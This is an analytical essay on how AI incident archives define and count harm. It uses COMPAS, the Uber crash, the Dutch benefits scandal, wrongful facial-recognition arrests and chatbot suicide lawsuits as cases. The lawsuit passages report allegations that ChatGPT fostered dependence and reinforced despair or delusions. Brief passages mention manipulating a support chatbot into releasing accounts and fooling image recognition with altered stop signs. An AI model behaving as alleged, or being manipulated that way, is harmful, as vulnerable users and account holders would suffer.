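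Northpointe answered that flagged defendants in both groups were about equally likely to be arrested again. ProPublica's own figures support this, with rearrest rates of 63% for flagged black defendants and 59% for flagged white defendants.

Neither pattern is visible in one person's file. If COMPAS flagged a black defendant and the police never arrested him again, the flag was a mistake, but so were 41% of the flags given to white defendants. Any imperfect forecast will make some mistakes, and nothing in his file shows whether he was unlucky or unfairly treated.

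Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two patterns are connected by simple arithmetic. It involves four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
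- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

They always satisfy this equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a share p of a group reoffends and the tool catches a fraction 1 − FNR of them, correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of false flags for each correct one, gives the share of the group that is falsely flagged. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate. So if two groups have the same PPV but different base rates p, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

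Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 40% of reoffenders.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Reoffend and are flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged people | 500 | 300 |
| Falsely flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

At the second group's rate, the first group would have had about 86 false flags instead of 200, so about 114 are excess. All 200 people were flagged and none reoffended, so an editor, like the doctor with the 200 death certificates, cannot tell which of them were the victims.

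The figure of 114 also depends on a baseline of 86 false flags in the first group. To reach that baseline while keeping the PPV at 60%, the tool would have to flag far fewer people, and would miss about 371 of the 500 reoffenders instead of 200. If better information let it make the same cut and still catch 300 reoffenders, about 78% of the people it flagged in the first group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the second. Members of the second group could then complain that a flag was less reliable for them.

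### Fair by one measure, unfair by another

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right because they were measuring different things. ProPublica measured how often people who did not reoffend were flagged, which matters most to a defendant who will not reoffend. For a judge looking at a flagged defendant, the most important measure is Northpointe's, which is how often flagged people reoffended.

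Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for tools that give probabilities. The first of their three conditions is that scores are accurate within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend. The second is that people who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who do reoffend also have the same average score in each group. All three can hold together only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and they can approximately hold only if one of those cases approximately holds. The result also applies to human judges who estimate risk. Anyone who writes an entry calling COMPAS simply "biased" or "fair" is therefore choosing between the conditions for the reader.

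The choice among these conditions need not be arbitrary. Kleinberg and colleagues think it crucial that scores mean the same thing for each group, and add that failing the other conditions may still matter. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and that much depends on how people use a score. If a flag brings a harsher penalty, the gap in average penalty between people in the two groups who don't reoffend equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. In the worked example, if every flag added 30 days in jail, non-reoffenders would serve an average of 12 extra days in the first group and about 5 in the second. Some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help, and there a false flag may be a benefit.

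The base rates are open to dispute because ProPublica counted arrests, not crimes. If the police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, that group's base rate will look too high. ProPublica cites Canadian researchers who raised this possibility about a different risk score. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a data processing error also raised ProPublica's overall two-year reoffending rate from about 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the share of flagged people who reoffend but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

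A neutral entry should give four counts for each group, showing how many people the tool flagged and did not flag among those who reoffended and among those who did not. A reader can calculate any flag-based measure from these counts. The entry should also give the score that triggered a flag, the definition of reoffending, the place and dates, and the decisions that depended on the score. It can then report that ProPublica objected to the gap in false positive rates and that Northpointe defended the tool on the grounds that a flag predicted reoffending about equally well in each group. Editors will often be unable to get this much detail. ProPublica got its data through a public records request in a state with strong open-records laws, but an editor working from a news article about a private company's hiring tool may have none of the counts.

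Even when a pattern is well documented, editors still have to decide how many incidents to record. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Paeth and colleagues found it unclear when the faulty algorithm entered the decision process. It was just as hard to say when the harm ended, because many children had gone into foster care. An editor could record one incident or one for every family, which would give very different totals.

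### Distress that builds up slowly

The AIID accepts psychological harm, and Atherton and McGregor ask editors to tie each entry to a specific event or a "traceable episode". That is easy for the Australian patient whose medical record falsely mentioned psychedelic mushrooms, because the appointment had a date and the false statement is in the record. It is harder for dependence. Someone might talk to a chatbot a little more each month, sleep less and gradually stop seeing friends. No single conversation passes the but-for test, because the outcome would have been much the same without it. The editor has to treat the whole period of use as the episode and accept an approximate starting date. A death linked to a chatbot has a date, although the decline before it may not.

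Many of the people most likely to suffer in this way were already unwell, but a system can still harm them. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prescribes a medicine to a patient who turns out to have a very rare allergy and suffers a reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor acted properly but clearly harmed the patient. The right comparison is between the same allergic patient with and without the medicine. Likewise, an editor should compare how a depressed user fared with a chatbot to how that same person would have fared without it, not to how a healthier user fared.

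Prior illness does make it harder to establish whether an AI system caused the harm. A person who was already depressed might have got worse anyway, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the system. Paeth and colleagues accept that such questions may be unanswerable, and argue that editors should record their uncertainty and carry on, as aviation investigators do.

Studies of average effects would not remove this uncertainty. Treatment 2 raised survival from 50% to 80% while killing some people who would have lived. A chatbot could also improve the average user's mood and leave some users worse off. This is a good reason to collect individual reports even about products that help most people. But the reports cannot show how common the harm is without data on exposure, meaning how many people used the product and could have been harmed.

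Distress is harder to verify than a broken leg, which shows up on an X-ray, because the evidence is often the person's own account. People can be right that they are distressed but wrong about the cause. Someone who depends heavily on a chatbot may feel better for it, while relatives think it is ruining that person's life.

The formal definitions leave open whose view should count. Richens and colleagues use the preferences of the person affected. Beckers and colleagues usually do the same but allow exceptions. If a parent refuses a child ice cream, for instance, the analyst may go by the parent's idea of what is good for the child. An archive can avoid ruling on this by recording whether the user, a relative or a doctor reported the harm. Requiring a consequence that other people can check, such as a hospital admission or a lost job, would make the entries more reliable but exclude people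 who suffer greatly while still going to work.

### Harm with no identifiable victim

The hardest cases for an archive of events are those in which the alleged victim is society. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 348* is an allegation that, after the 2020 American presidential election, YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to the users who most doubted the result. All three of the entry's reports concern the same study.

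Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022) recruited 361 American YouTube users through Facebook advertisements for that study, *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*. Participants logged in to their own accounts and installed a browser extension that saved the recommendations they saw. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a starting video. Participants then clicked through 20 videos by a fixed rule, such as always choosing the second recommendation, so that their own choices during the session would not influence what came next.

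The most sceptical participants saw about 12 videos on election fraud and the least sceptical about 4, according to CSMaP's *YouTube More Likely to Direct Election-Fraud Videos to Users Already Skeptical*, a summary from the New York University research centre behind the study. Each participant saw roughly 410 recommendations, so the shares were about 3% and 1%. Some of the extra videos endorsed the false claims of fraud and others reported them neutrally. Bisbee and colleagues did not control for the channels people subscribed to, so sceptics may have seen more of these videos partly because they already followed channels that began to cover the subject.

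It is unclear who was harmed. The study measured what YouTube recommended to people and did not test whether the videos changed anyone's beliefs. Bisbee and colleagues had no reason to think that their participants joined the rally of 6 January 2021 that preceded the attack on the Capitol. Nevertheless, the AIID entry lists "YouTube users skeptical of US election results" as the harmed party. Those users may well have welcomed the videos. Paeth and colleagues, who discuss this incident, doubt that the recommendations directly harmed them, but see a considerable danger to society if one accepts that polarised political debate is itself a harm.

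The AIID's current rules would allow a better label. Atherton and McGregor let editors name a social system as the harmed party, and in October 2026 they added "Information integrity" to the list of tags. But a new label wouldn't settle which baseline to use. The most sceptical users saw eight more videos than the least sceptical, but the difference might be close to zero if the baseline were what they would have looked for themselves. Eight videos are also unlikely to have made much difference to any one person, and the study did not measure how such recommendations affected the country when YouTube made them to millions of people.

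Leaving such cases out would be a loss, because journalists seldom notice a slow harm until a researcher measures it. But the archive presents Incident 348, which records a difference between groups, as an event with victims, dated 1 November 2020. A separate kind of entry for measured patterns would fit it better. The entry would give the number of people studied, the period, the rates compared and the feared harm. Editors could use the same form for COMPAS, and a study of 361 people's recommendations would no longer count the same as a fatal crash in a tally of incidents.

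## What individual cases show

A study can measure a pattern, as the YouTube researchers did, without identifying anyone who was harmed. Court files and official inquiries give enough detail about what happened to particular people to work out which kinds of record would have included a case, and how soon.

Three imaginary records make the comparison easier. The physical-safety record covers only death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. The severe-harm record covers grave harm of any type, such as a death, months in jail or the ruin of a household. The broad record covers every type of harm and has a low threshold, much like the AIID. All three depend on public sources, so they can't include an event until somebody reports it.

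### The death every record would include

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's operator was inattentive and poorly supervised, but the software was also flawed. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, trace the car's late reaction to a model that was poor at classifying people crossing outside a crosswalk as pedestrians. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path.

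All three records would have included the crash within days. A road death brings police and reporters to the scene, and it is clearly a harm. Hoffmann and Frase report that when annotators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classified incidents from the AIID, they identified death more consistently than any other harm.

Only a record that also includes near harms could have contained a warning. Paeth and colleagues cite one near harm from the AIID, an earlier episode in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights. The archive did not exist in 2018, so this warning is hypothetical. It would also have been imperfect, because running a red light is a different fault from failing to recognise a pedestrian. An engineer could have learned that Uber was testing cars on public roads before they were ready, but not which part of the software would fail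 next.

### A train crash and a bald referee

In 2017 a driverless metro train crashed into a wall in Delhi after staff failed to apply its brakes following a maintenance check. The train's AI had nothing to do with the accident, so it fails the but-for test in Hoffmann and Frase's definition, and they do not count it as an AI harm. An editor who saw only the headline would probably group it with the Uber crash.

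The crash belongs in a railway's accident record but in none of the three AI records, however serious the damage. A better automated train might have noticed that it was rolling and stopped itself, which is a reason to improve trains. But if every safeguard that a machine might have provided counted as a cause, almost any accident near a computer would become an AI incident. Early news reports seldom establish the cause of a crash, so an editor may have to include a case like this provisionally and remove it later.

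The Scottish football camera raises the opposite difficulty, because the AI plainly failed but the harm is doubtful. In October 2020 a club broadcast a match with an automatic camera meant to follow the ball, but the camera repeatedly mistook a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the play. Hoffmann and Frase write that some people might call this an inconvenience or a disappointment, while others might argue that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

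The camera would not qualify for the physical-safety or severe-harm records, but it might for a broad one. A physical definition also lets in trivial cases, since the rules the CSET annotators used count scraped skin as physical harm. The camera's error is instructive because it is easy to understand, and a similar confusion between two round objects could matter a great deal in a machine that sorts medical images or steers around obstacles. An editor could reasonably file it as an issue, which would keep the technical lesson without claiming that anyone at the match was harmed.

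### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Hoffmann and Frase explain that the model treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so it singled out immigrant families disproportionately. The authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, stopped their benefits and pushed many of them into debt. Paeth and colleagues add that many children went into foster care.

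The model selected families, but officials took their money, under rules that let them reclaim a full year's benefit over a mistake as small as a missing signature. A fairer model under the same rules would still have ruined families, though different ones, and the same biased model would have done much less damage under gentler rules. The but-for test gives a clear answer for the scandal as a whole, because the model helped determine who suffered. It often gives no answer for a single household, because some of the families the model selected might have come under suspicion anyway.

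In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The state also promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Because the inquiry and the data protection authority could demand documents, a record keeper can cite their findings instead of relying on press allegations.

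A physical-safety record would omit this failure, which brought down a government, because debt and discrimination don't cause bodily injury or property damage. This is a stronger argument against a physical definition than the usual complaint that intangible harms are hard to verify, because the families' financial losses were easy to verify and would still be left out. Hoffmann and Frase class financial loss as tangible, since a third party can check it in a bank statement, and the unequal treatment of immigrants as intangible.

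The severe-harm record and the broad record would both have included the scandal, but not early. The tax authority began using the model in 2013. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families, and in 2018 journalists exposed the risk system's role. Until then, a family told to repay money appeared to be in an ordinary dispute with a tax office. The parents did not know that a model had scored them, so they could not have reported an AI incident, even to an archive that wanted such reports.

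A broad definition would thus have kept the case on record but would not have brought it to light sooner. The authority itself could have provided an earlier warning if it had counted how often it flagged Dutch citizens and foreign nationals who had done nothing wrong. Judging COMPAS required the same counts. An archive built from news stories cannot produce them, but another benefits agency can learn from an entry on the Dutch case that it should.

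### Wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match

When American police have a picture of an unknown suspect, they can use software to search a database of photographs for similar faces. The search returns the closest matches even if the culprit's photograph is not in the database, so an innocent person who looks like the culprit may appear near the top. The danger to that person is greatest when an officer treats the resemblance as an identification.

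In Detroit, facial recognition software wrongly matched a picture of a shoplifter to Robert Williams's old driving licence photograph. Officers arrested him in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. In 2023, police in Florida arrested Richard Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a restaurant. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles away, but they relied on a software match to discount his alibi. He was later cleared and is suing.

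US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 after a facial recognition mistake. She was babysitting four young children at the time. She spent six months in jail and is now suing a detective and the city of Fargo for $10 million, as TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports.

A physical-safety record would leave out all three arrests, unless whoever kept it counted an arrest at gunpoint as a near harm. The severe-harm record would include Lipps's six months in jail but probably not Williams's 30 hours. Williams's arrest involved the same mistake more than five years earlier, so a police department that consulted only the severe-harm record would miss an earlier warning from a less harmful case. The broad record would include all three arrests, though such cases would often be added late, because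 reporters tend to learn of them when a prosecutor drops the charges or the arrested person goes to court.

Williams's case also changed police practice in Detroit. Under a settlement in June 2024, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would not arrest anyone on the basis of a facial recognition result alone. They also may not arrest someone because a witness picked the software's match from a photo line-up, unless independent evidence links the suspect to the crime. A witness is likely to pick a face that was chosen for its resemblance to the culprit, so the line-up can repeat the software's error while appearing to confirm the match. The city also agreed to train its officers and to review earlier cases in which it had used the technology to obtain arrest warrants.

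A written rule on face recognition is not enough if officers ignore it. Police policy in Florence, Kentucky, already treated a face recognition match only as a lead, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom a detective arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit, holding that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling does not decide whether the detective is liable. Even so, other police forces need to check that officers have independent evidence before they seek a warrant, as well as telling them that they should.

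None of these cases can establish that the software is biased. The evidence for that comes from testing. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 algorithms and found that many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white. The gap varied widely between algorithms and was very small for some of the most accurate. These figures come from comparing one photograph with another, but a police search compares one photograph with a whole database, so they do not give the chance of a wrongful arrest. An entry can cite the tests as a reason to suspect a fairness harm, but it should not present one man's arrest as an example of a measured disparity unless someone has tested the software involved.

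In June 2026, CBS News reported more than a dozen known wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition. That is a minimum, because an arrested person may never learn that police used the technology, and someone without a provable alibi may plead guilty to a crime somebody else committed.

### When distress ends in death

In the chatbot cases, families describe one type of harm turning into another. Mathias Habib, a boy in Lebanon, began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. He died by suicide in April 2026, aged 15. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, his family alleges that the chatbot began acting as a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and introduced bleak ideas about existence unprompted. By late March he was expressing suicidal thoughts. The family alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation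 or alert the emergency services, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. These details come from one side of a case that no jury has heard. If the family's account is right, for weeks the harm was a growing belief that life was suffering, and it became physical only at the end.

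Other plaintiffs describe a similar progression. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) brought together 12 suits against OpenAI. The lawyers who petitioned to join the suits allege that ChatGPT remembered intimate details, imitated human empathy, agreed with users' emotions, prompted them to continue and was available at any hour. They argue that these features made users dependent and could displace their relationships with other people. The chatbot then allegedly reinforced despair or delusions that a friend might have challenged.

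Seven of the suits came from the group that asked for coordination. Relatives brought four of them on behalf of someone who died, and surviving users brought the other three. A physical-safety record would include the four deaths and would probably leave out most or all of the survivors, even though the petitioners blame the same product and the same features. Two later plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of conversations with ChatGPT brought on psychosis. Tech Justice Law says they are now recovering. Their accounts may be especially valuable for preventing further deaths, because they can describe what the conversations were like and what helped them to stop.

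The survivors' cases also expose a gap in the broader classifications. When Hoffmann and Frase adapted their framework to the AIID in 2023, they created separate categories for harmful content, unequal treatment and violations of rights, but left psychological harm for a possible later edition. An annotator using that version could record a suicide as harm to physical health, but had no dedicated category for the months of dependence before it, so even a record with a broad scope may not show how a harm developed.

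The litigation began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The lawyers' petition in the OpenAI cases describes this as the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial tested the claim that the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

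Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that he, too, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Adam was at risk before he used ChatGPT and that it told him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides may be describing the transcripts accurately, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in another. It is harder to settle whether Adam would have died even if he had not used ChatGPT.

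By December 2026 the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits, Focal News reports, and the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, the stricter standards of product liability law do not apply. American courts have disagreed on the same question about social media. The National Law Review contrasts a California ruling that Facebook was more like a service with a federal ruling that examined each disputed feature separately. An archive does not need to wait for the dispute to be settled, because the outcome will affect who may have to pay but will not change what happened to the users.

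The range of people who say they were harmed has widened. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge has allowed a suit to proceed over a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI wanted the case to give way to a parallel state case. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge replied that whether the chatbot encouraged harm to others and whether it encouraged self-harm were not necessarily the same question. A record keeper could usefully make the same distinction and list the user and his mother as separate victims, since different safeguards might have protected each.

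Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. Their main charge is that the company told the public its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the examples in the complaints are mostly physical harms or harms that can lead to them, including suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions. The states also allege financial harm, damage to critical thinking and misuse of children's data. Their lawyers could have led with any of these harms and evidently found bodily harm the most persuasive, but they treat delusion and dependence as part of the same case.

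A record's scope has less effect than one might expect on how soon it could have included these cases. A suicide does not look like an AI incident until someone reads the conversations. Habib's family waited three months for information while Lebanese investigators examined his devices, and they sued six months after his death. People keeping either a physical-safety record or a broad one would probably have learned of his case from the lawsuit. The broad record's advantage is that it could already have included accounts from survivors such as Hill and Works, if they had come forward earlier.

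The company running a system may know of a danger much sooner than the public. On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed and injured people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families of the victims allege that OpenAI had already flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). In September, new plaintiffs alleged that public relations officials had overruled the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this description of its decisions, as OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports. Either way, the alleged warning was in the company's internal files, where no public archive could have found it. A confidential record that covered dangerous conversations as well as injuries could have included it before the shooting.

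### Why more cases do not give a rate

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm can happen. A few cases can reveal a shared mechanism, as the wrongful arrests do, and early signs that somebody missed. But a long list of cases cannot show how common the harm is without data on exposure. The dozen or so known wrongful arrests would imply a much higher rate if police had made a thousand searches than if they had made a million.

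Trends are just as difficult to interpret, because the entries being counted can differ in kind. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a search of the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The search found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Both of the 2024 entries concerned individual suicides. Only six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people, and some of those involved self-harm or suicidal thoughts rather than a death. Three more reported safety tests in which researchers had drawn dangerous answers from chatbots, and the other three were composite accounts, including one based on a warning from the American Psychological Association.

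So the number of entries about individual people rose from two to six, and even that increase has several possible explanations. Chatbots may have become more dangerous, or more people may have been using them. The lawyers' petition in the California cases cites company figures showing that ChatGPT gained more than 200 million weekly users between March and August 2025. Reporters were also more likely to look for a chatbot's role in a suicide after the Garcia suit made headlines.

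The known cases are unlikely to be typical either. News-based archives favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. When Hoffmann and Frase examined the AIID's sources in March 2023, more than 99% of its reports were in English. Lawsuits narrow the range of cases further, because a family needs evidence, a lawyer and a court that will hear the case. Habib's father is the first plaintiff from the Middle East in the coordinated California litigation, and his son's death became widely known after he found American lawyers. Without them, the death might well be missing from all three records.

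## How archive editors draw the line, and how far they agree

When a news story or lawsuit reaches an archive, an editor has to decide whether it describes an AI incident. The AIID's editors follow a guide that Atherton and McGregor greatly expanded in October 2026. They define an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated". The harm need only be alleged because editors do not investigate. They record what public sources claim and word each entry accordingly. If a court finds that a company broke the law, the entry can state this as fact, but if the company settles without admitting anything, the wrongdoing remains an allegation.

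Almost any type of harm can qualify. Atherton and McGregor's list includes injury, psychological harm, financial loss, damaged reputation, environmental damage and interference with civil liberties. Editors exclude cases mainly by asking five questions: was there a specific event, was an AI system involved, did it help cause the harm, did harm occur or nearly occur, and is the evidence good enough?

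### The five questions

An incident must be an event or series of events that an editor can trace. A crash involving a self-driving car qualifies, but a paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack does not, because nobody has carried out the attack. Unfair treatment qualifies when a consequential decision, such as a rejection or an investigation, affected an identifiable person or group. A biased hiring tool's treatment of women who applied for jobs through it would count, but a general worry about such tools would not. If the unfairness lasted for years, editors date the incident to the first documented harm.

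Editors need to know that AI was involved, but not which product. A law firm's court filing with invented citations can qualify even if the firm never names the tool, as long as a source establishes that AI produced the errors. Editors should not record a misleading video as AI-generated on suspicion alone. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may have to reclassify the entry or remove it.

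Editors use the but-for test to decide causation, and AI does not have to be the only or main cause. An attack meets this test if someone manipulates a support chatbot into handing over another person's account. Atherton and McGregor reject a case in which a company gathers employee data for an AI project and then exposes it through ordinary failures of access control. A literal but-for test might include this case, since without the project there might have been no data to expose. They exclude it by asking what would have happened without something the system did, produced or failed to do, and here the system did nothing.

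Near harm is harder to define. If a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event is a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. Without a rule like this, every harmful request that a chatbot refused could count as a near harm. The distinction can still seem arbitrary, since the robot may have been equally dangerous in both cases and an engineer might learn as much from the automatic shutdown.

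Hoffmann and Frase draw a similar line with the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light. The result is harm if the car injures a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps out of the way, and only an issue if the junction is empty. The software makes the same mistake each time, so an archive limited to harm and near misses would leave out some of the evidence that the software is faulty.

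Editors also have to separate harm from inconvenience. An unjustified account suspension or a court filing that lawyers had to correct may be serious enough to count. A chatbot outage that draws thousands of complaints does not count unless it has a consequence such as interrupting emergency care. An invented citation counts once a lawyer files it with a court, but not if someone catches it in a private draft. A false or offensive chatbot reply is not enough by itself, so editors look for evidence that somebody relied on it, suffered psychological injury or had repeated harmful conversations.

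Finally, at least one source must support the essential facts. A first-hand social media post can do this if it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it. Atherton and McGregor advise against relying on a screenshot that nobody can trace to its origin.

The guide also lists material that editors should normally exclude, including forecasts, thought experiments, general criticism of a product, and errors that occur only in testing. An editor can override these exclusions if a source documents a concrete event. Editors may also depart from the guide's other rules when following them strictly would make an entry less accurate or less fair to the evidence. This flexibility is sensible for an archive that covers systems as different as cars and chatbots, but it means two careful editors could follow the same guide and reach different decisions.

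### Issues, variants and the checkpoint reports

The AIID originally had only one category, the incident, and excluded reports that did not describe one. After two years, the archive held more than 300 incidents and its editors had a backlog of worrying reports that did not qualify. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a second category, the issue, for harm that has "yet to occur or be detected". They modelled it on the CVE list of software weaknesses.

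On the AIID's blog, McGregor and colleagues gave three examples of reports that did not count as incidents. One was about an AI "prosecutor" in China that could supposedly press charges with 97% accuracy. They considered harm inevitable, but it had not happened yet. Another warned about deepfakes in online dating without citing a specific case. The third showed that small changes to a stop sign could fool image recognition software, but nobody had used the trick to cause harm.

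A harder case concerned facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The AIID had received at least nine reports about it, but its editors had not accepted them as an incident and were waiting for a known case in which the software misidentified a Palestinian. McGregor and colleagues acknowledged that an editor could instead treat the system's existence as affecting Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. However, the case might then fail the but-for test, because the people running the checkpoints might impose the same harms without the software.

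The answer depends on which harm the editor has in mind. Soldiers could still stop and question people without the software, so that harm may well fail the test. The loss of privacy from automatic face scanning would largely disappear with the software, so it passes. An editor who waits for a misidentification also assumes that the harm lies in the software's mistakes, but people who object to surveillance object to correct matches too. Atherton and McGregor now list privacy among the interests an incident can harm, so an editor today could probably accept a well-documented deployment of this kind.

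Classifying the reports as issues keeps them in the archive, searchable alongside incidents, without counting the people at the checkpoints as harmed. The lower category may also encourage companies to report problems. McGregor and colleagues suggested that if governments began to penalise companies for hiding incidents, a company could first report a problem as an issue and leave the classification until later.

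The same proposal introduced variants as a way to record repeated harms. If the checkpoint software misidentified many people, each case after the first would be a variant of the original incident. Editors would number the fourth variant of incident 123 as AIID:123.4. McGregor and colleagues also hoped that developers would use collections of variants as test data, running new systems on the inputs that had caused earlier failures.

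Atherton and McGregor apply the category narrowly. If nobody knows which system was involved in one of two events, they usually prefer to link them as related incidents. An editor can also create a new incident when merging events would hide an important difference in who was involved, where they happened or how institutions responded.

### Campaigns and studies of groups

A propaganda campaign may involve hundreds of posts over several years. Editors can file it as one incident if a source presents it as a single operation with the same actors, tools, targets and aim. They can also file part of it separately if that part has distinguishing features, such as its own victim or consequences. Paeth and colleagues cite a broad AIID entry on Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine, and a separate one on a deepfake that targeted Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president.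 Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create an entry for every post or image, but one campaign can still add several incidents to the archive's total.

Studies of groups have become harder to admit as incidents. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AIID chose to index harm to society as incidents even when nobody could identify an individual victim, and gave the study of YouTube's election fraud recommendations as an example. Under the October 2026 guide, a study that reports a pattern without identifying particular cases counts as an issue, so a similar study would probably not become an incident today.

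COMPAS is a less clear case. ProPublica measured a statistical disparity, but courts in one county used the scores to make decisions about identifiable defendants. Atherton and McGregor allow a claim of discrimination when a source describes a "bounded deployment" and decisions that an editor can trace, so COMPAS would probably qualify.

Requiring a specific event excludes more cases of unfairness than of injury, because an editor may have to file a difference in rates alone as an issue rather than an incident. An archive can therefore define harm very broadly and still undercount fairness harm.

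### What the OECD and AIAAIC count

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions, following a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. An incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. The harm must fall into one of four groups: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of certain legal protections; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard.

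The OECD's definition treats psychological harm as harm to health and financial loss as harm to property. Damage to an individual's reputation comes under rights, but damage to an organisation's reputation comes under property. Discrimination would normally come under rights too, so an editor applying the definition has to ask whether the treatment violated a right or broke the law. An AIID editor only has to find a documented adverse consequence. The OECD's test depends less on an editor's own view of fairness because it uses legal standards, but those standards vary between countries.

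The OECD's definition also covers harm from developing a system. Perset and Aranda note that training a model on proprietary information could infringe copyright before many people have used the model. Atherton and McGregor warn AIID editors not to treat an event as an AI incident merely because somebody collected data to train AI.

AIAAIC is broader in a different way, because it records controversies as well as incidents. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm". In its public submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC says it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a public backlash. This fits the archive's origins as a project on reputational risk, since a company can suffer a scandal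 before anyone proves that its system hurt somebody.

Under these rules, the three archives would probably classify the same cases differently:

| Case | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker stops a robot just before it injures someone | Incident | Hazard | Incident, if it becomes public |
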